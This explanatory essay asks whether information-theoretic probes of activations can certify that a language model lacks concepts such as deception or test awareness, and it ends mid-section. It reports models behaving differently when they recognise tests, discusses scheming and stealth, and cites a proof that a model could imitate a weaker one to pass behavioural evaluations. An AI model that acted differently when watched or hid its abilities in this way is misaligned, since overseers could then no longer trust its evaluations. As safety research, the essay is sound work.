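# Can information-theoretic probes certify that a model lacks a dangerous concept?

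## What it means to say that a model lacks a concept

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, before it produces an output. To find out what information those numbers contain, researchers train a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input or the reply from them. The property might be that a sentence is in French or that a prompt comes from a test. An information-theoretic probe measures how much information the numbers contain about that property.

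Most probing work tries to find concepts that a model represents. In AI safety there is also demand for the opposite result, where a probe finds nothing and a developer concludes that the model lacks a dangerous concept, such as deceiving its user. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, noted that researchers commonly take low probe performance as a sign that the property is missing. Whether this inference is justified depends first on what "missing" means.

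### Activations, labels and probes

An activation, R, is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and token position (a token is a word or a piece of one). The concept label, C, is the value, usually yes or no, that someone has given each example for the concept under study. A probe learns to predict C from R while the network stays fixed. The most common kind is the linear probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives its formula as essentially g(W·R + b). The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight in W, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a function g that turns the total into a probability. More expressive probes add one or more nonlinear layers between the activation and the output.

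Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built an especially simple one for six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. Following a recipe that Hua and colleagues had published in 2025, they took the same 16 pairs of prompts, one member of each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference between the two activations at the last token. That average is a direction in the space of activations, and the position of a new activation along it is the probe's score. They then tried the score on 100 real conversations and 100 items from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer of every model it separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

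As a running example, a model's activation at the layer of interest consists of 4,096 numbers. A team collects 10,000 prompts, labels half of them yes ("this is a test") and half no, and records one activation for each. A linear probe on these activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers. Suppose the team trains the probe on 8,000 of the prompts. A standard counting theorem for hyperplanes implies that if those prompts were labelled at random instead, a linear probe could still fit every label about 98% of the time, barring special coincidences in how the activations are arranged. Training accuracy is therefore useless as evidence, and the team has to judge the probe by its score on the 2,000 prompts held back.

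### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures the average surprise in learning the value of a variable. For the label it is

H(C) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

and for a balanced yes/no label this comes to −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. (In bits, with logarithms to base 2, it is exactly 1.) The conditional entropy H(C|R) is the surprise that remains once R is known. Mutual information is the difference:

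I(R;C) = H(C) − H(C|R).

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates mutual information with smoke and fire. Knowing whether there is smoke makes us less uncertain about whether there is fire. Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent. It cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about either variable, because the uncertainty that remains after learning the other cannot be negative. In the standing example, no probe can find more than 0.693 nats.

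If a probe's yes/no guess is right 90% of the time for both labels, the remaining uncertainty about the label is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats, so the guess carries 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of information. A guess that is right 55% of the time carries only 0.005 nats. Near chance, the information shrinks with the square of the probe's advantage over guessing, so a probe that carries close to zero nats can still beat guessing by several percentage points.

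### Two dangerous concepts, and why anyone wants a proof

Deception and situational awareness are the two cases that matter most. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver believes to be false. Because it is doubtful that AI systems have intentions or beliefs, Berger also gives a definition that doesn't require them, under which deception is behaviour that causes false beliefs, or lets them continue, and that occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues) defines situational awareness as a model's awareness of itself and its circumstances, together with its ability to discover and use facts about them. This includes evaluation awareness,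 a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Both concepts bear on scheming, the covert pursuit of an objective the developer did not intend. Phuong and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, want developers to rule out harm from scheming before deploying a model, and offer a template for doing so. They argue that severe harm requires both stealth at the level of top humans and basic situational awareness, so developers need only show that a model lacks one of them. They accept the argument for any model that passes fewer than 9 of their 11 awareness challenges or fewer than 4 of their 5 stealth challenges. The models they tried, from early 2025, passed 3 awareness challenges and 2 stealth challenges.

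All of that evidence is behavioural, and behavioural evidence is unreliable when the question is whether a model can recognise a test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an illicit shortcut in 34% of runs on one task, but in 7% when it was told in an added first line that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fortune (2025) had already reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator of Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested.

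*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that a model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can in principle imitate a weaker model exactly, so no behavioural test can tell the two apart. A safety case that argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is not imitating a weaker one. This gives developers who have to sign such a case, and regulators who have to judge it, a reason to examine the model's internals.

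An unqualified claim that the newest models lack test awareness would probably be false. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. Absence claims are more likely to hold for weaker models or narrower labels.

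The label also needs care, because a claim of absence covers only that label. Berger gives the example of Bronston, a witness who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account and replied that his company had once had one. The reply was true but hid the fact that he had also had personal accounts. A probe for false statements could miss this kind of deception. Choosing a label is even harder for test awareness. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found at OpenAI that telling an agent it was under evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was for, rightly or wrongly, shifted the rate substantially. A team that showed the absence of "this is a test" would not have shown the absence of "this is a test of whether I obey warnings", which may be the label that matters.

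### Four things that "lacks the concept" may mean

With the label settled, the claim is still ambiguous between at least four statements:

- The activations carry no information about the label, so that I(R;C) = 0.
- No probe of a specified kind can read the label from the activations.
- The model does not use whatever information its activations carry.
- The model could not readily acquire the concept, for instance through a little further training.

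A representation can contain information that a given probe cannot extract. Suppose two coordinates of R are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is yes when their signs agree. Every weighted sum of the two coordinates has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but their product predicts the label without error, recovering all 0.693 nats of it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives real-world examples. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only further processing makes it easy to read off, and an encrypted file represents its contents only for someone with the key. The information that the best member of a given probe family can extract is called usable information, and a claim about it is weaker than a claim about information as such.

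A model uses information about a concept only if that information causally affects its behaviour, which a successful probe does not show. In human vision, experimenters can decode the category of a seen object across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it (*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, 2026). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes of a language model can reach the same accuracy along different directions, and accuracy does not reveal which of these, if any, the model uses. The usual test is to subtract from each activation its component along the probe's direction, run the rest of the network and look for a change in behaviour. A clear drop in performance is evidence that the model used the information. No change is only weak evidence that it did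 not, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a redundant copy or another pathway may have kept the behaviour going.

Baker and colleagues observe that fine-tuning (further training for a new purpose) needs only the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original model used it. The Olmo models in Heidari and colleagues' study are consistent with this. Before fine-tuning, both base models already separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, but the larger one showed any sign of test awareness in only 0.9% of its outputs. That share was 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. A claim about what a model's activations hold therefore applies only to its current weights.

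How the four statements relate depends on how much of the model R covers. If R covers every token position at a layer, everything downstream is a function of R, so zero information in R rules out use in later layers. If R is the activation at one position, as in the running example, zero information in R doesn't rule out use, because later layers can get the information from other positions. In either case, a linear probe's failure is weak evidence about use, because there are many later layers and they are nonlinear.

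### Carrying information and exploiting it

Philosophers who write about representation have long distinguished the first three of these. Yetman counts an internal state as representing a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but only someone who can navigate by it can exploit that information. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate, so for Yetman the map does not represent the ink. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, lists three similar criteria: information, use, and the possibility of misrepresentation. Yetman rejects the last.

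On these accounts, carrying information about a concept is not enough to represent it, because nearly everything correlates with something. A model might well fail to represent deception even if its activations carried a lot of information about it. A proof that I(R;C) = 0 would therefore establish far more than is needed to deny that the model represents the concept.

Meeting all of these criteria shows that a representation is present, but failing one does not strictly show that it is absent. Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary, and Harding calls the criteria building blocks rather than a definition.

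### Why absence is harder to show than presence

The same lopsidedness appears in the mathematics. A probe's output g(R) is a calculation on R, and no calculation on R can add information about C, so

I(R;C) ≥ I(g(R);C) for every probe g.

One good probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, regardless of how other probes perform. The probe's log loss also gives a lower bound. Log loss is the average, over fresh prompts, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. In the standing example, a loss of 0.60 nats shows that R carries at least 0.693 − 0.60 = 0.093 nats, up to sampling error. A probe that learned nothing has a loss of 0.693 nats and gives a lower bound of zero, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

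Showing that a model lacks a concept requires an upper bound on what any probe could recover, including probes nobody has tried. Mahran proves a version of this for single pairs of inputs. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the model's activations for them must differ, but if it gives the same output, the activations may still differ unless the probe preserves all the information it reads. A probe that reduces 4,096 numbers to a yes or no discards almost all of it. The theorem covers exact distinctions, so it leaves open whether one could bound the information statistically, on average over many prompts.

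A failed probe doesn't prove that a model lacks a concept, and there is some disagreement about how much evidence it provides. Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing, because the probe may have been too weak. Yetman agrees about any single probe, and compares it to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but the child's getting stuck doesn't show that an adult would. Yetman also holds, however, that if all attempted probes fail, that is strong, though defeasible, evidence that the information is absent. This seems to overstate the evidence unless the probes differ in which encodings they can detect. A hundred linear probes would all fail to detect a concept encoded by whether two coordinates have the same sign, so the failures after the first would add no evidence.

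Suppose the team's linear probe gets exactly half of its 2,000 held-back prompts right. The 95% margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the team can be fairly sure that the probe's true accuracy is no higher than about 52%. That figure is an upper confidence bound (a number computed from data that exceeds the true quantity with a stated probability), but it applies only to this one probe. A certificate of absence would have to specify the quantity it bounds, the probe family, the distribution of prompts, the confidence level and the margin, which is the largest effect the team is prepared to call negligible. For example, it might state with 95% confidence that, on prompts drawn like these, no linear probe with bounded weights extracts more than 0.01 nats about the label from this layer and token position. Even that certificate would allow for a probe that is right 57% of the time.

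## Why the mutual information is almost never zero

The strongest absence claim is that the activations carry no information about the concept, or I(R;C) = 0. This is false for most labels anyone would want to certify, and one can show it without training a probe. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, an activation almost always carries as much information about the label as the prompt does, which is the most it can carry.

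### What a network can do to information

Write S for the prompt. With the weights fixed, R is a calculation on S, so it can add no information about C, just as a probe can add none to R. This is the data processing inequality:

I(S;C) ≥ I(R;C).

The gap between the two sides has an exact form. One can split the information that S and R jointly carry about C in two ways:

I(S;C) + I(R;C|S) = I(R;C) + I(S;C|R),

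where the bar means "once the variable after it is known". The term I(R;C|S) is zero, because anyone who has the prompt can compute the activation and learns nothing new from it. The network therefore loses exactly I(S;C|R), which is whatever the prompt would still reveal about the label to someone who already had the activation.

The loss is positive only if the network gives the same activation to prompts that differ in how likely the label is to be yes. If every prompt gets its own activation (the map is injective), the activation identifies the prompt, so nothing is lost and I(R;C) = I(S;C).

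### The argument about BERT and the replies to it

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this reasoning to BERT, an early language model that gives each word a vector depending on the whole sentence. They assumed that no two of these vectors are ever exactly equal. The assumption is mild, since there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors, although it ignores rounding. It means that one could in principle run BERT backwards, from vectors to sentence. Applying the inequality in both directions gives

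I(S;C) ≥ I(BERT(S);C) ≥ I(S;C),

so all three are equal. BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would tell us about the language and nothing about BERT.

Real probes are far from perfect. "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compares BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot carry less information about parts of speech than fastText's, yet in six of eleven languages the estimates for BERT were no higher. In Turkish, the best probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set.

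The main replies accept the theorem and question the quantity. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommended that researchers study how easily a probe can extract information. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, tried to measure this by replacing the ideal reader, who knows the true distribution, with an agent that starts from prior beliefs and updates them on N labelled examples, d_N. Their Bayesian mutual information is

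I_θ(R→C | d_N) = H_θ(C | d_N) − H_θ(C | R, d_N),

where each H is the agent's average surprise at the labels that actually occur. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this can rise when someone processes the data into a handier form. It can also be negative. In one of their examples two variables are unrelated, but the agent starts out believing that they tend to match. With two classes, it gives a match probability 2/3 and a mismatch 1/3. Each happens half the time, so its average surprise is 0.752 nats, against 0.693 if it had ignored the second variable. The extra knowledge has cost it 0.059 nats. Something similar happened with real data: given very few examples, an agent using BERT's vectors did worse than one that only tallied how often each label occurs.

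This helps with comparing representations, but it is less useful for showing that a concept is absent. A low value means that one agent, with one prior and N examples, could not exploit the activations, and an agent with more data might. As N grows, the quantity converges to the ordinary mutual information if the agent's beliefs allow for the true distribution. Otherwise it converges to the usable information for the agent's probe family, which is the more promising basis for a certificate.

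### Why different prompts get different activations

Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that no two vectors coincide. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for decoder-only transformers, the GPT-style design in which the activation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. If the vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite, the initial weights are drawn at random, and training runs for any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one no two possible prompts have the same last-token activation at the final layer.

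A toy network with a single weight θ shows how the proof works. Its activation is θ for one prompt and θ² for another, so the two activations are equal only when θ is exactly 0 or 1.

The proof begins with the smoothness of the network. For two given prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their activations, where θ now stands for all the weights. Attention, normalisation and the usual activation functions are real-analytic, which means that near any point a convergent power series reproduces them exactly. Since h combines such functions, it is real-analytic too, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like the two points in the toy case. The proof therefore needs only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, the proof uses weights that reduce the network to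 its embeddings, the vectors through which tokens and positions enter it. If they differ only at earlier tokens, it uses weights that make one attention head carry the first differing token to the last position.

Finitely many prompts form finitely many pairs, so their collision sets together still have no volume. Standard random initialisation draws the weights from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, so the probability that the initial weights land in any of these sets is zero.

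Training could in principle move the weights to values where two prompts collide. In the toy network, a gradient step of size 1 on the loss θ²/2 sends every θ to θ − θ = 0, where the two prompts collide. With a step size η below 1, the new weight is (1 − η)θ, which still has a density. Nikolaou and colleagues show that in the general case, too, the weights still have a density after each step. The determinant of the step's matrix of derivatives is zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Everywhere else the step is locally reversible, so it cannot squeeze a region with positive volume into one with zero volume. The argument for random initialisation therefore applies again after each step.

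*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the result to every layer and to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. The extension treats weights as exact real numbers and excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues' claim that injectivity is guaranteed in practical training pipelines seems too strong. The theorem is a good reason to expect no collisions in a deployed model, but direct evidence requires searching for them.

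### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code and compared the last-token activations of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two activations as a collision if they were less than one millionth apart, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. This is a tiny sample of the possible pairs, since single-token prompts alone make 34 billion for one small model. Storing the weights in 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions either.

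Rounding the activations themselves is riskier. Von Strauss found no collisions with 8-bit activations, but found 1,713 colliding pairs with 4-bit ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Some prompts come close to colliding even without such rounding. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that, if information about position fades with distance, the last-token activations of a text and of the same text with its last token repeated once more come arbitrarily close as the text grows. In Gemma 7B, strings of about 50 repeated digits brought the difference near the limit of machine precision, but adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations well apart. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, because a distance that is positive in exact arithmetic can still round to zero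 on a computer.

A few collisions would barely reduce the mutual information. In the standing example, with 10,000 prompts and a balanced label, suppose that 100 prompts shared an activation with a prompt of the opposite label. Even if the activation were useless for predicting the label of those 100, the mutual information would fall by at most 0.01 × 0.693 = 0.007 nats. It would reach zero only if the network merged prompts on a massive scale, with the same proportion of yes and no labels in every group that shared an activation.

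Researchers have also recovered the text directly. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed all 100 of their test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's activations at a single layer. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search and recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. Both methods need the activations at every token position. The last-token activation alone identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovering it efficiently to future work.

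### What follows for the label

Suppose the prompt determines the label, as it would if the team labelled its prompts by reading them. The last-token activation determines the prompt and the prompt determines the label, so no uncertainty remains once R is known:

I(R;C) = H(C) − H(C|R) = 0.693 − 0 = 0.693 nats.

This is the maximum, and the team knows it before training a probe. The same holds for any other balanced label that the prompt determines, such as whether the prompt has an even number of letters. It even holds for labels assigned by tossing a coin once for every possible prompt and recording the results. If the prompt only partly determines the label, then I(R;C) = I(S;C), which is zero only if the yes prompts and the no prompts have exactly the same distribution.

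This undermines Yetman's view that the failure of every attempted probe is strong evidence that the information is absent. If the prompt determines the label, the last-token activation contains the information about it, however many probes fail. Nikolaou and colleagues make the same point about failed probes. Failed probes can still be evidence that the information is hard to extract, but that is a different claim and needs its own measure.

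### The same value for an untrained network

The theorem already holds at initialisation, so a network with random weights carries the same 0.693 nats about "this is a test" as a trained model that reliably recognises tests. Mutual information therefore does not distinguish a model that has the concept from one that lacks it. The spacing of the activations may not change with learning either. When von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, the separation between the hardest-to-distinguish prompts, relative to the size of the activations, stayed at about 0.2 throughout.

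*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) found the same problem in causal abstraction, a more demanding method. It looks for a translation between a network's activations and the variables of a simple algorithm, such that altering either one changes the output in the same way. In one experiment, the model read sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. A flexible nonlinear translation matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size tested, including two sizes that fail to learn the task even when fully trained. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear translations came close to a perfect match only at the end of training. Trained and untrained networks could be told apart only when the researchers limited how complicated the translation could be.

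Ordinary probes follow a similar pattern. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some accuracy from a BERT model whose weights had all been randomised. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), probes on two randomly initialised models did better than always guessing the most common label, but far worse than probes on the trained versions. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, and finds a large gap between trained and random networks.

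The salmon paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and using the result as the baseline. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) sets the stricter standard that an ideal probe should have low accuracy on a random model. The baseline also matters for claims that a concept is absent. If the test prompts use different words from ordinary prompts, a linear probe may beat guessing even on an untrained network. The claim that no linear probe beats guessing would then be false of a network that has no concepts at all.

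### Labels that the prompt does not determine

The argument for 0.693 nats does not apply to labels that the prompt doesn't determine, such as whether the model's upcoming reply will be deceptive. The model uses its last-token activation to compute a probability for each possible next token and then samples one, so the prompt determines the probability of a deceptive reply but not whether the reply is deceptive. Suppose a model deceives in 20% of its replies to half the prompts and never on the rest. Then H(C) is 0.325 nats, the average uncertainty about C once R is known is 0.250, and I(R;C) is only 0.075. If the model instead deceived in 10% of its replies to every prompt, the mutual information would be exactly zero, and a certificate saying so would be correct even though the model sometimes deceives.

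The mutual information depends on the token at which the activation is measured. The activation at the last token of the finished reply determines both the prompt and the reply, so it again contains full information about any label that depends only on those two. The activation at a token in the middle of the prompt contains no information about later text beyond what the text so far already suggests.

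A text may carry no information about its writer's intention. If the label records whether a tester or a customer sent a request, and both are equally likely to send any given text, then I(S;C) = 0. By the data processing inequality, no network's activations carry any information about that label. This is true even of a model that would recognise a test from the slightest hint in the wording.

A model's own intention is a harder case. If the intention is a fact about a fixed model's computation on a prompt, then the prompt determines it, even if no reader could detect it in the text, and I(R;C) = H(C) again. The argument fails only if the intention depends on something R does not cover, such as random draws in reasoning the model has yet to write. If the model never forms the intention, the label is always no, and H(C) and the mutual information are both zero. But to establish that, the team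 would need the correct label for every prompt, which is what it was trying to find out.

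## How neural estimators measure mutual information and what a low reading means

When the prompt does not determine the label, as with whether the coming reply will be deceptive, I(R;C) can't be derived from theory, so a team has to estimate it from examples. Activations of 4,096 numbers almost never repeat, so the team can't do this by counting how often each activation occurs with each label. Variational estimators instead use a formula that turns any function of an activation and a label into a lower bound on the mutual information. They train a neural network, called the critic, to approximate the function that makes this bound as large as possible.

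### True pairs and shuffled pairs

The critic learns from true pairs, which join an activation to the label of its own prompt, and shuffled pairs, which join an activation to the label of another prompt. To make the shuffled pairs, the team randomly permutes the labels and leaves the activations in place. Each activation and label still occurs as often as before, but any connection between them disappears. With a balanced yes/no label, half of the shuffled pairs will still have the correct label by chance.

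Write P for the distribution of true pairs, Q for that of shuffled pairs, and E_P and E_Q for averages over them. The density ratio ρ(R,C) is the number of times likelier a pair is under P than under Q. Mutual information is the average of its logarithm over the true pairs:

I(R;C) = E_P[ln ρ].

If activation and label are independent, shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution, so ρ is 1 everywhere and the mutual information is zero. In practice ρ is unknown, so the critic T(R,C) has to learn an approximation of log ρ.

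### MINE

The mutual information neural estimator, MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan:

I(R;C) ≥ E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T].

The critic raises the right-hand side by giving high outputs to true pairs and low outputs to shuffled ones, but the right-hand side can never exceed I(R;C). Dividing e^T by its average over the shuffled pairs gives a function that averages 1 under Q, so multiplying Q by this function produces another probability distribution, P′. The right-hand side equals I(R;C) minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to P′, an average log ratio that is never negative. It equals I(R;C) exactly when P′ = P, which happens when T is ln ρ plus any constant.

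Suppose, for example, that the activation is a single sign that matches a balanced label 90% of the time, so it carries 0.368 nats of information about the label. The critic outputs a value a when the two match and 0 when they don't. Matches make up 90% of true pairs and 50% of shuffled ones, so the bound is 0.9a − ln(0.5e^a + 0.5). The bound is 0.280 nats at a = 1, reaches the true value of 0.368 at a = ln 9, and falls to 0.275 at a = 4.

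With real data, sample averages replace E_P and E_Q, and the guarantee weakens. The logarithm of a sample average is on average lower than the logarithm of the true average, so MINE subtracts too little and its reading is too high. The same effect biases the gradients that train the critic, and Belghazi and colleagues countered this bias with a moving average over batches. Scoring the critic on its training pairs biases the reading further upward, because the critic can memorise them.

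Adding the same constant to every output of the critic leaves the bound unchanged, so training doesn't fix the outputs' overall level, and this can make the estimate unstable. In *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization*, Choi and Lee (2020) tested MINE on a random integer paired with itself, where the mutual information is known exactly. With batches of 100, the estimate converged, but the two averages used to compute it kept drifting in parallel. With batches of 32, the estimate diverged. Pairs that never occur in the true data appear only in the shuffled average, so training always pushes their outputs down. Choi and Lee stopped the drift by adding a penalty that keeps the shuffled average close to a fixed value.

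### NWJ, InfoNCE and SMILE

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan gave a bound without the logarithm, usually called NWJ:

I(R;C) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[e^(T−1)].

Sample averages now estimate both terms without bias, but the critic has to get the constant right, since only T = ln ρ + 1 attains the maximum. In the toy case, the critic with a = ln 9, which was perfect for MINE, gives an NWJ value of only 0.138 nats. NWJ also uses the exponential of the critic's output without taking a logarithm afterward, so a moderately large output can produce a number too large for a computer to store. In Choi and Lee's small-batch runs, NWJ's critic outputs exploded.

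InfoNCE, from van den Oord and colleagues, makes its shuffled pairs inside the batch. It pairs each activation with all n labels in the batch and rewards the critic for scoring the true partner above the average:

I(R;C) ≥ E[ (1/n) Σᵢ ln ( e^T(Rᵢ,Cᵢ) / ((1/n) Σⱼ e^T(Rᵢ,Cⱼ)) ) ].

The true pair also appears in the denominator, so the fraction can't exceed n and the estimate can't exceed ln n. With a batch size of n = 128, the ceiling is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. InfoNCE estimates vary little, but they are too low whenever the true value is near or above the ceiling. The number of critic evaluations also grows with n². McAllester and Stratos proved that every distribution-free lower bound has a similar logarithmic limit. The ceiling doesn't matter for a yes/no label, which carries at most 0.693 nats.

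*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced SMILE. SMILE trains its critic T to distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones, which yields an estimate of ln ρ. It then applies MINE's formula, but clips e^T to between e^−τ and e^τ before averaging it over the shuffled pairs, so a few extreme pairs can't dominate the average. In one test on simulated data, NWJ's variance was nearly a hundred times SMILE's, and their bias was similar.

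Clipping removes the guarantee, however, so the reading can exceed the true mutual information. With τ = 5, a critic that output 10 for every pair would give a reading of 10 − 5 = 5 nats for unrelated variables. Training the critic as a classifier discourages such outputs, but overestimates still occur, as a later experiment in this section shows. Choi and Lee also found that when the critic is trained directly on the clipped formula, outputs beyond the threshold have no gradient and the critic can stop learning.

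### The variance theorem

MINE and NWJ both have to average e^T over shuffled pairs, and Song and Ermon proved that this becomes exponentially hard as the information grows. Suppose the critic is already perfect, so that the average to estimate is that of ρ itself over n shuffled pairs. Its true value is 1. The variance of ρ under Q is

E_Q[ρ²] − 1 = E_P[ρ] − 1 ≥ e^(E_P[ln ρ]) − 1 = e^I − 1.

The first equality holds because weighting shuffled pairs by ρ turns them into true pairs, and the inequality is Jensen's. The variance of an average of n independent values is n times smaller, so the estimate has a variance of at least

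(e^I − 1)/n.

This holds for NWJ at every n and for MINE in the limit of large n. Other critics can have lower variance, but they give a looser bound.

At I = 10 nats, e^I − 1 is 22,025, so an estimate with a standard deviation of 1 nat requires about 22,000 shuffled pairs, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats requires 2.2 million. It takes this many because nearly all of the average comes from rare shuffled pairs that look like true pairs, and a small sample contains none of them.

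For a yes/no label, I is at most ln 2, so e^I − 1 is at most 1 and the theorem's lower bound on the variance is at most 1/n. A small lower bound doesn't guarantee a small variance, but here the variance of ρ is never above 1, so the average over 2,000 shuffled pairs has a standard deviation of at most 0.022. The theorem therefore seriously limits measurements of how much information two activations share, but not measurements of what an activation reveals about a yes/no label.

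### Three consistency tests

An estimator can be precise and still wrong. Since nobody knows the true mutual information between real images, Song and Ermon checked whether estimates obey three laws that the true quantity obeys:

- Independent variables should give zero.
- Processing a variable should not add information, so giving the estimator a variable together with a function of it should leave the reading unchanged.
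- Two independent copies of a pair should give twice the reading of one.

The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with X the image and Y its top rows. When Y contained no rows, InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE all gave about zero, but a fourth method, which models the distributions themselves instead of their ratio, did not. On the processing test, MINE failed on the digits and the fourth method failed on the photographs. On the doubling test, InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE all failed unless Y had very few rows. With more rows, their readings for two images approached the reading for one, so they missed about half of the information. The fourth method passed this test almost perfectly. No estimator passed all three tests on both kinds of image.

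Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, object that such ratios can be highly misleading because they compare estimates with each other and never with the true value. That is a fair criticism of using the ratios to rank estimators, but an estimator that breaks one of the laws must still be wrong somewhere. Passing the independence test is weaker support for a claim of absence than it seems. It shows that the critic reads zero when the variables share no information, but a team that has obtained a zero needs to know that the critic reads zero only in that case.

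### A classifier probe is already such an estimator

The lower bound that comes from an ordinary probe's log loss (also called cross-entropy) is a variational bound too. With q(C|R) for the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, it reads

I(R;C) ≥ H(C) − E_P[−ln q(C|R)].

The concept's entropy H(C) minus a probe's expected cross-entropy loss is a lower bound on the mutual information I(C;R). Song and Ermon list this bound among the variational methods and attribute it to Barber and Agakov. It holds because the loss is the sum of two terms. The first is H(C|R), the uncertainty that even a perfect reader of the activations would have. The second is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which is never negative.

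For a yes/no label, MINE adds very little to this. Any critic can be turned into a probe by setting

q(c|R) = p(c) e^T(R,c) / Σ p(c′) e^T(R,c′),

where p(c) is the share of examples with label c and the sum runs over the two labels. Substituting this q into the log-loss bound gives

E_P[T] − E_R[ln Σ p(c′) e^T(R,c′)].

The probe's bound uses MINE's formula but takes the logarithm separately for each activation instead of once for the overall average. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the probe's bound is at least as high as the one MINE gets from the same critic. It is also easier to compute because the team can sum over the two labels exactly. The team therefore needs to estimate only an average loss on held-out prompts, without shuffled pairs or an average of exponentials.

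MINE is more useful when the second variable has too many values to sum over, for instance when it is another activation. It also doesn't require H(C), which is easy to determine for a yes/no label but often impossible for a continuous one. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that a probe's loss depends on how complex its target is and may not track the true mutual information. Subtracting the loss from H(C) corrects for the target's complexity but not for the probe's own shortcomings, which is why BERT's vectors could seem to hold less information about parts of speech than fastText's.

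### Two causes of a reading near zero

The log-loss bound can be written as an equation:

reading = I(R;C) − average divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's.

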